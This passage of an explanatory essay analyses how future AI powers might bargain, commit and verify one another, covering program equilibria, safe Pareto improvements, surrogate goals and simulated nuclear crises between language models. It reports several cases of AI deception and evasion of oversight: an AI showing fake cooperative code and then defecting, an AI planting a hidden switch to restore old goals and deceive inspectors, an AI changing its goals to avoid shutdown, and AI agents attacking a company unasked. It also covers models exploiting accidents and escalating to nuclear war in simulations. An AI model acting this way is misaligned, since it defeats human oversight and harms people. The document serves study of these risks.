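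Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a solution in which each side hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program. Both sides submit the same program, which disarms if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise. The programs match, so both sides disarm and get 50. If B submits a different program, A's program arms and B gets at most 30. Neither side can gain by changing its program, even though they play only once and no court enforces the result.

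Tennenholtz proved that this works in any game, with any number of players. Any combination of strategies can be a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The others' programs sustain it by punishing a player who submits a different program.

Requiring identical text makes this fragile. Two developers might write programs that do the same thing, but an extra comment in one of them would lead both sides to arm. Researchers have tried to fix this with programs that reason about each other's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and his colleagues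 have shown that two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different program, which usually simulates the other one and copies its choice. Occasionally it cooperates without running a simulation, which stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. If it does so 5 percent of the time, a chain of simulations involves about 20 programs on average. A rival that always arms would get an average of 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 32 units, still far less than 50. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports that programs of this kind support far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

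Real AI powers would probably see only part of one another's code. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This worries the researchers because AI systems might also cooperate against human oversight.

### Promises that depend on promises

A conditional commitment is a binding policy whose content depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. One example is a program that disarms only if its rival has a matching program. Careless conditional commitments can be impossible to fulfill together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

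Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. Each shop would have to state what it charges in response to every possible advertisement. Kalai and colleagues also give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards a tough one. For each spouse, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as hiring a tough one, so both hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

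Kalai and colleagues prove that, with suitable commitments, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. Each player can still choose to act without committing. Clifton relies on this result to argue that his list of the causes of conflict is complete.

Some of these results are possible only with a shared lottery. Suppose two powers, A and B, contest a prize worth 10. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If they randomise independently, they can get at most about 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. A shared coin toss to decide which one fights gives each an expected 5. They can toss it without trusting each other if each secretly chooses 0 or 1, with A winning if the numbers match and B winning if they differ. As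 long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot influence the odds.

Kalai and colleagues describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything similar would be practical. The theorem also allows many equilibria. Every split of the 100 units that gives A between 50 and 70 is possible, and if A's program accepts no less than 65 while B's accepts no less than 45, they may still fight. Because of such clashes, some researchers fear a race to commit first.

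### Sharing secrets safely

So far we have assumed that each side knows how strong the other is. If they don't, a side may put itself in danger by proving its strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country that could avoid war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but refuses because they would also discover its weak point.

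Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak and a 20 percent chance that it is strong. A would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and war again costs each side 10 units. A therefore demands 90 units. A weak B would agree, but a strong B would fight because it would expect 50 units from war. If B could prove its strength, they might settle on 40 units for A and 60 for B, which is better for both than war.

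Now suppose B's weak point is at one of two sites. If A attacks the right one, A gains 8 units and B loses 15, but if A attacks the wrong one, A loses 12. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2 units on average. After an inspection, A would know where to strike and B would end with 60 − 15 = 45 units, so B does better by keeping the location secret and fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its strength only if A has already committed to the 40–60 split and to not exploiting the weak point. If A's commitment is missing or different, B reveals nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind make an efficient agreement an equilibrium even when the players have secrets, though the players may still end up in a different equilibrium.

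To do this in practice, Clifton suggests that each AI system could copy itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would then send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. In the example, A might receive only the message "40 to 60", from which A could learn that B is strong but not where B is weak. Both sides would need to be sure that nothing else leaked out and that the copies were deleted afterwards, so the computer running them could not belong to just one side.

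### Is the copy the real system?

All of these schemes assume that the code an AI shows is the code that determines its actions. *Proof of Collusion*, an online discussion of trust between AI agents, describes a simple way to cheat. An AI writes a cooperative program such as DupocBot, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate and then defects. Every proof about the program may be correct, but the program doesn't control what the AI does.

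One proposal is to check the hardware as well as the code. Secure boot makes a computer start only with approved software, and a secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can provide evidence of what is running inside it. Since a dishonest manufacturer could undermine both, the inspectors would also have to audit the chip designs and the factories. Even then, they would only know what is running on the machines they inspected, and the AI system being inspected could have another version of itself somewhere else, ready to start later.

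Building a joint successor avoids part of this problem, because neither side has to prove what its old code was. The two sides could build the new system at a site they both monitor, and transfer their resources to it gradually. Suppose A holds 60 units and B holds 40, and at each step A transfers 3 units and then B transfers 2. If B stops after A's transfer, A has risked only those 3 units. After 11 steps the successor holds 55 units, more than A and B have left between them, and could force either of them to complete the transfer. But gradual transfer doesn't reveal resources that B never declared.

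### Can anyone read an AI's goals?

Proofs about programs work best when the programs are short and written line by line. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* asks whether proving anything useful about such a network is computationally feasible. One reply was that superintelligent systems may no longer be neural networks by the time the question matters.

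To merge, two AIs might only need to find the part of each network that represents its goals, without turning those goals into a formula. They could then build a successor that combined the outputs of both parts. Nobody knows whether a network's goals are separate enough from the rest of it for this to work. If they usually aren't, systems with separable goals might have an advantage, since others could merge with them.

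The same difficulty weakens Dai's claim that a new system is easier to check. Two AIs can watch every step of its training and still not know what goals it has learned. AI developers already have this problem, since they choose the training data and still cannot be sure what goals a model will learn. A value merger therefore needs a reliable way to give a system particular goals, because otherwise the successor might not have the goals the AIs agreed on.

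Clifton adds that some facts may be impossible to summarise. A large AI civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that the only way to discover it is to run simulations that require a lot of computation. Even with complete access, inspectors might not learn it in time.

### Copies, successors and hidden switches

Even an honest AI might later change its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might do this to win others' trust. They imagine a paperclip-making AI that expects its programmers to turn it off. The programmers would not believe a promise to look after them, because the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So the AI changes its goals to give their wishes equal weight, since it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they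 shut it down.

An AI that can rewrite its own goals can use this ability to make its commitments more credible only if others can see at least part of those goals. The ability also makes reputation less useful, because a system might keep its word for years, then change its goals and stop. Miller and colleagues also warn that an AI could plant a hidden mechanism to restore its old goals later, then erase its memory of having planted it. The AI could then sincerely tell an inspector that it will keep the agreement.

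Agreements must cover both present and future versions of a system. If each of 50 copies independently had a 1 percent chance of escaping the agreement, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one did. An escaped copy is much less dangerous if it has no chips or electricity, so it may be more practical for AI powers to monitor one another's hardware than every copy of their software, although this will work less well if algorithms keep getting more efficient.

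### Growth, newcomers and disputes

An agreement also has to hold when power shifts. In the earlier two-period example, B attacked because A was about to become much stronger and could not commit to sharing later. An agreement that bound A to compensate B or to limit its own growth would have prevented the war.

Letting the shares change automatically as the powers grow would remove the stronger side's reason to break the deal, but it would also reward arming. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, each side's share equals its chance of winning a war, and A can raise its chance from 0.6 to 0.7 by spending 5 units on weapons. A does so because it gains 10 units for 5. B then does the same, which returns the split to 60–40 and leaves both sides 5 units poorer. Fixed shares avoid this waste but depend more heavily on the promise being binding.

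When a new power arrives, the existing powers have to decide who will give up resources for its share. Suppose C arrives and A and B agree to offer it 10 units to avoid a fight. If they contribute in proportion to their 60–40 split, A gives up 6 and B gives up 4. Without such a rule, each would prefer that the other contribute, and C could offer its support to whichever side promised more. A merged successor would not have this problem, since it has a single pool of resources.

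Disputes will arise even if everyone is honest. If inspectors have a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one false report within five years. Tennenholtz's programs punish any difference, which would do great harm after a false report. A fine of 2 units would do much less harm, but too small a fine would make cheating worthwhile.

Clifton suggests having a fallback bargaining procedure ready in case the commitments conflict. For example, if A demands 65 of 100 units and B demands 45, they could have agreed beforehand to take the midpoint between their proposals, which is 60 to 40. But if they know about this rule, each has a reason to exaggerate its demand. Safe Pareto improvements are a more careful attempt to design a fallback that leaves nobody worse off.

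### Does a merger end multipolarity?

If all the AI powers hand everything to one successor, the result is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Dai reached this conclusion in 2008, when he wrote that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily to get the most out of cooperation. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their goals to match. They might need a trusted third party to check that each had done so, and the process could then stop at two large blocs because no third party would be left.

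A group of separate minds might also act as a singleton. In *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), a published transcript, one speaker applies this idea to the Culture, the society run by powerful AI Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. The speaker thinks the Minds, though separate, have something like merged values and so would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive.

Unlike a singleton created by conquest, one created by merger would pursue several sets of goals. It would also remove many dangers of a multipolar world, since there would be no rival to strike first and no balance of power to shift. However, if the parties had made a mistake in the successor's goals, no other power could correct it. Anyone whose goals were left out would be no better off than under a conqueror. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that AIs would respect people's property if they used the same laws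 to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that merged AIs would not need such laws.

Agreements between programs need not go this far. A and B can each keep their own assets and goals, and peace would depend on two conditional commitments instead of a central authority. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include some shared codes of conduct, so a very strict set of commitments might still count as one. But A and B would remain separate powers, and they could later negotiate a different agreement if the first allowed it.

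## How could negotiations fail even among highly capable AI systems?

The tools that make promises binding can also prevent a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will never accept less than 60 percent of it. Each hopes that its rival, facing a fixed demand, will settle for 40. But verifying what a rival has done takes time. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, both AIs may lock in their demands before either learns that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can give way.

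This story is an example of miscoordination, one of the causes of conflict on Clifton's list. Neither side is spiteful or has misjudged the other's strength.

### The race to commit first

Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, contest 100 units. Each would lose 30 units in a war, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 from fighting. If neither locks in a demand, they split the units 50–50. If only A locks in a demand for 60, B takes 40 because that beats 20. If both lock in a demand for 60, they fight because the demands add up to more than 100.

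Locking in gains A 10 units if B stays flexible. If B locks in too, A ends with 20 units instead of the 40 it would have had by staying flexible. A therefore expects to gain from locking in whenever it thinks the chance that B will lock in is below one third. If each side thinks there is a one-quarter chance that the other will lock in, both lock in and end with 20 units each.

Faster checking helps only if the two sides don't rush to commit. Suppose each picks a random moment in a 30-day period to commit, and news of a commitment takes three days to arrive. The chance that both commit without seeing each other's move is 19 percent. With a one-day delay, it is about 7 percent. But whoever commits first gets 60 units, so both have a reason to commit on the first day. If they do, even a one-day delay is too long for either to learn of the other's commitment before making its own.

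*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes commitment races as a trap for "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent does not care how its situation came about, so it will give way to a rival that committed first, even if the rival did so purely to exploit it. Rivals know this, so they commit early, before thinking much about what they are committing to.

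DiGiovanni points out that A invites exploitation if it tries to avoid conflict by promising to drop its demand when B has made an incompatible one. If B learns that A will back down, B can safely lock in 60, or even 75, since A would still prefer 25 to a war. A can foresee this and may decide to keep its demand unconditional. B reasons the same way, so the two can still lock in incompatible demands.

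A could instead back down only some of the time. Suppose A always accepts an even split but accepts a demand for 60 with a probability of 0.7. B then expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 from demanding 60, which is less than the 50 it would get from an even split, so it has no reason to demand more if it knows A's policy. But B may have committed to demanding 60 earlier, when it expected A to be more likely to give in, or it may sincerely believe that 60 is its fair share. In either case, there is a 30 percent chance of war.

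Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, during which each side announces its commitment but can still withdraw it. A and B would then see that their commitments clash before either became binding. However, each would still want the other to withdraw, so the contest would move to the end of the waiting period.

### Better tools can bring worse results

If neither side can bind itself, A's threat to fight unless it gets 60 units is a bluff, because A would rather have 40 than a war. The two sides may haggle for a long time, but they will probably settle. A modest improvement in commitment technology makes war more likely if it lets both sides bind themselves while neither can immediately see what the other has done. Each could then commit to fighting for a share that the other has already committed to refusing.

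Further improvement could solve the problem by letting each side's commitment depend on the other's, as in the program equilibria of the previous section. But even perfect tools of this kind only make a peaceful outcome possible. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. The first employer values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, while the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1 and not meeting at 0.

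Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's code. One available program demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way if the other program is "always my slot". If each side thinks its rival will probably submit this flexible program, its own best choice is "always my slot". Both then submit that, and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other perfectly, but only after their owners have chosen them.

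### What is a safe Pareto improvement?

If AI systems can clash even with perfect tools, it makes sense to limit the damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. People usually need to know what would have happened otherwise to recognise one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two people who could either receive $5 each or play Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Whether they should take the money depends on how they would have played. If each expects the other to swerve, both may refuse it.

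Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to avoid this difficulty. In the general form that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, a safe Pareto improvement is a function *f* that changes the agents' strategies. Each agent must do at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p* for every combination of original strategies *p*, and at least one agent must do strictly better for some *p*. The improvement is "safe" because no agent does worse whatever the original strategies were, so the agents don't need to predict how they would have bargained or agree on what is fair.

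Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people replace the game with another that has the same strategic structure but better results. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| What the players choose | Original game | New game |
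|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Because the payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, a player who would have dared in the original game should also dare in the new one. Neither player does worse in any row, so both should prefer the new game whatever they believe about each other.

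The extra value comes from player 2's option to concede, which raises the total payoff to 8 but gives all of it to player 1, so player 2 would normally never use it. In the new game, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement turns their answers into actions and payments. For instance, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 respectively. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they crash or both swerve.

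The method assumes that players treat two games with the same structure alike, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states explicitly. It also needs some unused value. In the contest over 100 units, every peaceful split already uses all 100, so A and B cannot improve all the results at once. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help by buying a contract whose payout depends on the result, somewhat like an insurer. Almost any game then has a safe improvement, unless its total payoff never varies. But AI powers that dominate the world may struggle to find an outsider rich enough to insure them.

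### Surrogate goals

An agent can make threats less harmful by building a successor that cares about something new and otherwise unimportant, so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

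Suppose B demands 20 units from A and threatens to bomb A's factories if it refuses. If B bombed them, A would lose 50 units and B would lose 6. A gives in to such threats 70 percent of the time. B therefore expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 6 = 12.2, and A expects to lose 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29.

A builds a successor that hates a meaningless radio signal as much as it hates losing the factories. B would lose 5 units by sending the signal. If the successor gives in to this threat just as often, B expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5, slightly more than before, so it threatens to send the signal. A now expects to lose only 14 units, because the factories survive even when the threat fails.

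The plan does not, and must not, make A harder to threaten. If B suspected that A would give in to the signal only 68 percent of the time, B would expect 12.0 units and go back to bombs. A could offset that suspicion by choosing a signal that takes less to send. If sending it took 2 units, B would expect almost 13 even at the lower rate. But if A gave in too readily, B would make threats it would not otherwise have made.

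### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program deals with clashing demands more directly. It contains an ordinary bargaining program, which it runs unchanged if the rival does not renegotiate. If the rival does renegotiate, each side works out how the two ordinary programs would interact. If they would fight, each side names a less destructive outcome, and if both name the same one, it replaces the fight.

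In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 percent share. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they still make these incompatible demands, but both then propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. This outcome is still bad, but it is better for both than the device going off.

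The fallback can be much less destructive. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest replacing a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning, like the one in Powell's argument. In the contest over 100 units, a fair draw would give A and B an expected 50 each, instead of the 20 each would expect from war. Single combat between champions is an old, imperfect precedent for settling a war this way.

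### When would both sides agree?

An improvement that benefits everyone is no use if some party refuses it or prefers a different one. If A wants the fallback to be a lottery with even odds and B wants one that favours B, they still have a dispute, but now it is about which fallback to use. Researchers call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each side announces a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the sets overlap, the sides use a rule known to both to pick an outcome from the overlap. Each set must also depend on the rival's program. Otherwise, a player that added a modest fallback to be safe might end up with it against a rival that would have accepted something better for that player.

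The paper's main result sets a floor for each player, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. Under the paper's assumptions, a player whose program might leave someone below their floor always has an alternative program that it likes at least as well, and if every player uses these alternatives, nobody ends up below their floor.

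In the contest over 100 units, if the only possible peaceful splits are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, the floor guarantees each side at least 40 units, compared with 20 from war. But if 90–10 were also possible, the floor would fall to 10, which is worthless as a guarantee to a side that can get 20 by fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their method cannot, in general, guarantee more than the floor.

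The result also depends on these assumptions:

- Each side can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs.
- The sides choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
- Each is certain that its rival will not bargain harder because it has offered to renegotiate.
- A side that expects the same payoff either way prefers the program that allows more fallbacks.

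The third assumption is the most doubtful. DiGiovanni defends it by supposing that A offers the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against those who renegotiate, so a rival that did would lose it. But B might not look at A's offer that closely, and might bargain harder against anyone who renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published algorithm offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. He expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not confirmed it.

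### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

If an AI system knows that a clash will do less damage, it has less reason to avoid one. Insurers call this moral hazard. A safe Pareto improvement leaves all parties better off for any given set of original strategies, but the parties may choose different strategies if they expect the improvement.

Suppose each side in the contest over 100 units locks in a demand for 60 just often enough that its rival does equally well by locking in or staying flexible. The table shows the results as clashes become less damaging. In the last two rows, locking in is always at least as good as staying flexible, so both sides do it every time.

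| Each side's payoff from a clash | Chance that each side locks in | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 50 |

A fallback that raises the clash payoff from 20 to 40 leaves both sides worse off on average, because they then clash every time. Only a nearly harmless fallback, such as the lottery, makes up for the extra clashes. If both sides had kept locking in one third of the time, a fallback worth 40 would have raised their average payoff to 48.9.

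Each side will therefore want proof that its rival has not raised its demands. One possible test is whether A demands the same as it would if B had refused to take part. A stricter test is whether A demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that B would refuse. Suppose A demands 60 percent whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that B would refuse. A then passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second test is necessary. Both tests concern what A would have done in another situation, which may be much harder for B to verify than what A's program does now.

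### Decisions that rule an improvement out

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but he worries that people or early AI systems will accidentally make this impossible. A government might order its AI to carry out every threat exactly as stated, which would leave no room for a fallback. Sensible safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed every human, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to ask. The exception would have to be hard to abuse, since a misaligned AI might use it as an excuse to change its values.

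Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its developers set the demands first, knowing that any threats will target something they don't care about, they may ask for more.

AI powers may still have reason to make some commitments early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties share uncertainty about the future. If A and B each have an even chance of being ahead in five years, both might agree now to share equally. Once they know who is ahead, the leader has no reason to agree to equal shares.

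The research agenda came out in April 2026, after a February workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*. The group plans to test whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule improvements out, study when agents would accept improvements, and prepare to hand some of this research to AI assistants. DiGiovanni reports that current models are "mostly poor" at reasoning about these ideas, even with substantial context. He describes this as anecdotal, and models have improved since April. Still, skill at mathematics or programming may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of bargaining.

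### Will the tools arrive in time?

Clifton worries that AI systems will be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make trustworthy commitments. This worry also applies to safe Pareto improvements, because an AI that uses a renegotiation program has to show its rival how it makes decisions and prove that it cannot secretly change that process.

Negotiations could fail if AI systems can lock in simple demands before they can prove that they are bound by conditional commitments. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an AI called Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated conditional program but cannot yet prove that she is bound by it, while Bob can already lock in a high demand. Alice might respond by closing the channels through which she would learn of his commitment. If Bob knows she has done this, he has less reason to make the demand, because he cannot expect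 it to influence her. But Bob could close his channels too, and both could then commit without seeing what the other has done.

A leader could also lose its advantage by becoming transparent. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack takes 20 days to prepare, a defence takes 15, and the leader is 10 days ahead, so it wins with five days to spare. If it spends six days redesigning itself so that its rival can inspect it, its lead shrinks to four days and the rival's defence is ready one day before the attack. The leader has given up certain victory for the chance of a deal. A follower has a similar problem, because the same six days would delay its defence. Both could agree to stop and redesign themselves together, but they lack a way to bind themselves to that agreement.

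### What greater intelligence would and would not solve

More intelligent systems would make some of these failures less likely. They should understand surrogate goals without needing research to explain them, and they could probably find fallbacks that human negotiators would miss. They might also invent faster ways to verify commitments, and better estimates of the odds would make it easier to agree on a fair lottery.

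Intelligence does not remove the advantage of committing first. It could even increase that advantage, because an AI that predicts its rivals well will see when a rival's tough commitment would make it give way. A rival that knows this has more reason to make that commitment. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating its rivals until it had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

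Negotiations could fail even if very intelligent agents reach the same theory of rational choice and realise that they think alike, which some people expect would lead them all to commit to fair demands. Two agents can share a theory and still apply it differently. One might think a fair division of space gives each AI power an equal share, while the other thinks shares should reflect how many beings each power represents. Both could reason perfectly and still lock in demands that add up to more than all the space available.

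Greater intelligence also can't undo a binding commitment that has already been made. If a less capable predecessor or a government has already built a system that must demand 60 percent, making that system more intelligent won't lower the demand.

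## How do present AI systems behave when they bargain, threaten and coordinate?

The AI powers discussed so far are hypothetical, but real AI systems have threatened one another in simulated wars and played games that test cooperation. In July 2026, hundreds of them worked together to attack a company, though nobody had asked them to. None of these systems holds power of its own, so their behavior is mostly evidence of habits that a future AI power might inherit.

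In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market. Clifton uses "miscoordination" more broadly, to include cases where two AI powers lock in incompatible demands, which Hammond and colleagues would call conflict. The paper also points out that agents can be perfectly loyal to their owners and still end up in conflict, because the owners may want different things.

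### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle conflict by having them play the leaders of rival nuclear states. He reports that two studies from 2024 had already found that models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and that one of the studies found models more aggressive than human experts.

Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, two fictional states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, competed for territory. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, described only in words, from complete surrender to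 a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Any nuclear option carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the player who took the action knew it was an accident.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
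| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The wins leave out games between copies. The percentages cover each model's 14 appearances, two of which come from the game against itself.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one player reached tactical nuclear use or a higher level of escalation. Two of the higher options are threats, so this figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases involved GPT-5.2. Payne's main text attributes those two to accidents that raised a lesser choice to the maximum, but several of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

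Opponents seldom backed down after threats. They de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats, and after 18 percent of those that reached nuclear use. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. At most, a model reduced its level of violence. These figures do not show that the threats had no effect, because that would require comparing them with how often players de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

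GPT-5.2's behavior depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it announced restraint and then followed through. Its opponents treated its statements as credible and kept advancing, and it lost every game against another model. A credible promise not to overreact can therefore weaken deterrence. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

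An AI power might make the same mistake if it judged a rival by its record. A long history of restraint shows how a system behaves in situations it has already faced, but may reveal little about what it will do when it is about to lose everything. Any agreement that relies on reputation has the same problem. However, Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because some scenarios with deadlines also told the players that the enemy was about to launch a surprise attack or overthrow their government.

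Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Players could have announced that an action was a mistake, but some looked for ways to benefit from it instead. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, planned to exploit its rival's belief that it was more reckless than it was. If AI powers reasoned like this, false alarms would be harder to clear up, because the side that caused one might prefer to keep quiet.

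### How much do the crisis games show?

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. War weakened both sides' forces but carried no other penalty, so a player could win outright with an all-out nuclear attack. In Fearon's model, rivals have a reason to settle because both lose something by fighting. Payne's game had very little of this shared loss, and the players had no way to commit to a division of the territory. The game therefore tests how AI systems use threats, but it is a poor guide to whether they would reach a settlement.

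Another rule may have encouraged nuclear use. A strategic nuclear threat had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. This gave any player who wanted that full effect a reason to use one, whether or not the models' reasoning took the rule into account.

Some of the reasoning also came from the instructions. In every game where one state was overtaking the other, Payne found players arguing that they had to act before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive attack. But Claude explained one such decision by citing a line in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. In the scenario about a feared first strike, the instructions included the claim that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that follows instructions like these may just be playing its assigned role well.

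Models given the same scenario behaved very differently, which is Payne's best reply to the objection that the prompt explains their behavior. In a crisis over keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond saying that they were considering nuclear weapons. The prompt alone cannot explain this difference, so training must matter too. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which rewards harmless answers, but he cannot confirm this without details of OpenAI's training.

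Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. A more basic limit is that the models had nothing to lose. A model that loses a simulated war keeps no memory of it and has no cities, projects or copies of itself to rebuild. The games therefore cannot show what would deter an AI system that did have something to lose.

### Cooperation in repeated games

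Simpler games allow cooperation as well as conflict. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits the other now may suffer for it in later rounds. Payne describes a 2025 tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in this game. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who cheated it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings and did very badly there as a result. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents.

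These habits resemble what the models' successors did in the nuclear games without deadlines. If such habits last from one generation of models to the next, a rival could learn to predict them, which would make the models easier to reach agreements with but also easier to exploit. GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines suggests that these predictions can fail when the stakes appear highest.

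Models have more trouble when they must settle on one of several good outcomes. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a 2023 experiment in which models often failed to choose the best action in the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, and both do badly if each insists on their own choice. Two AI powers face a similar problem on a larger scale when several peaceful divisions are possible. The survey also reports that models show strategic reasoning in bargaining and pricing games and can use past data to bid sensibly in auctions. However, a model that is good at getting a favourable price may still fail to keep a long-term agreement, or to recognise whether a rival will keep one.

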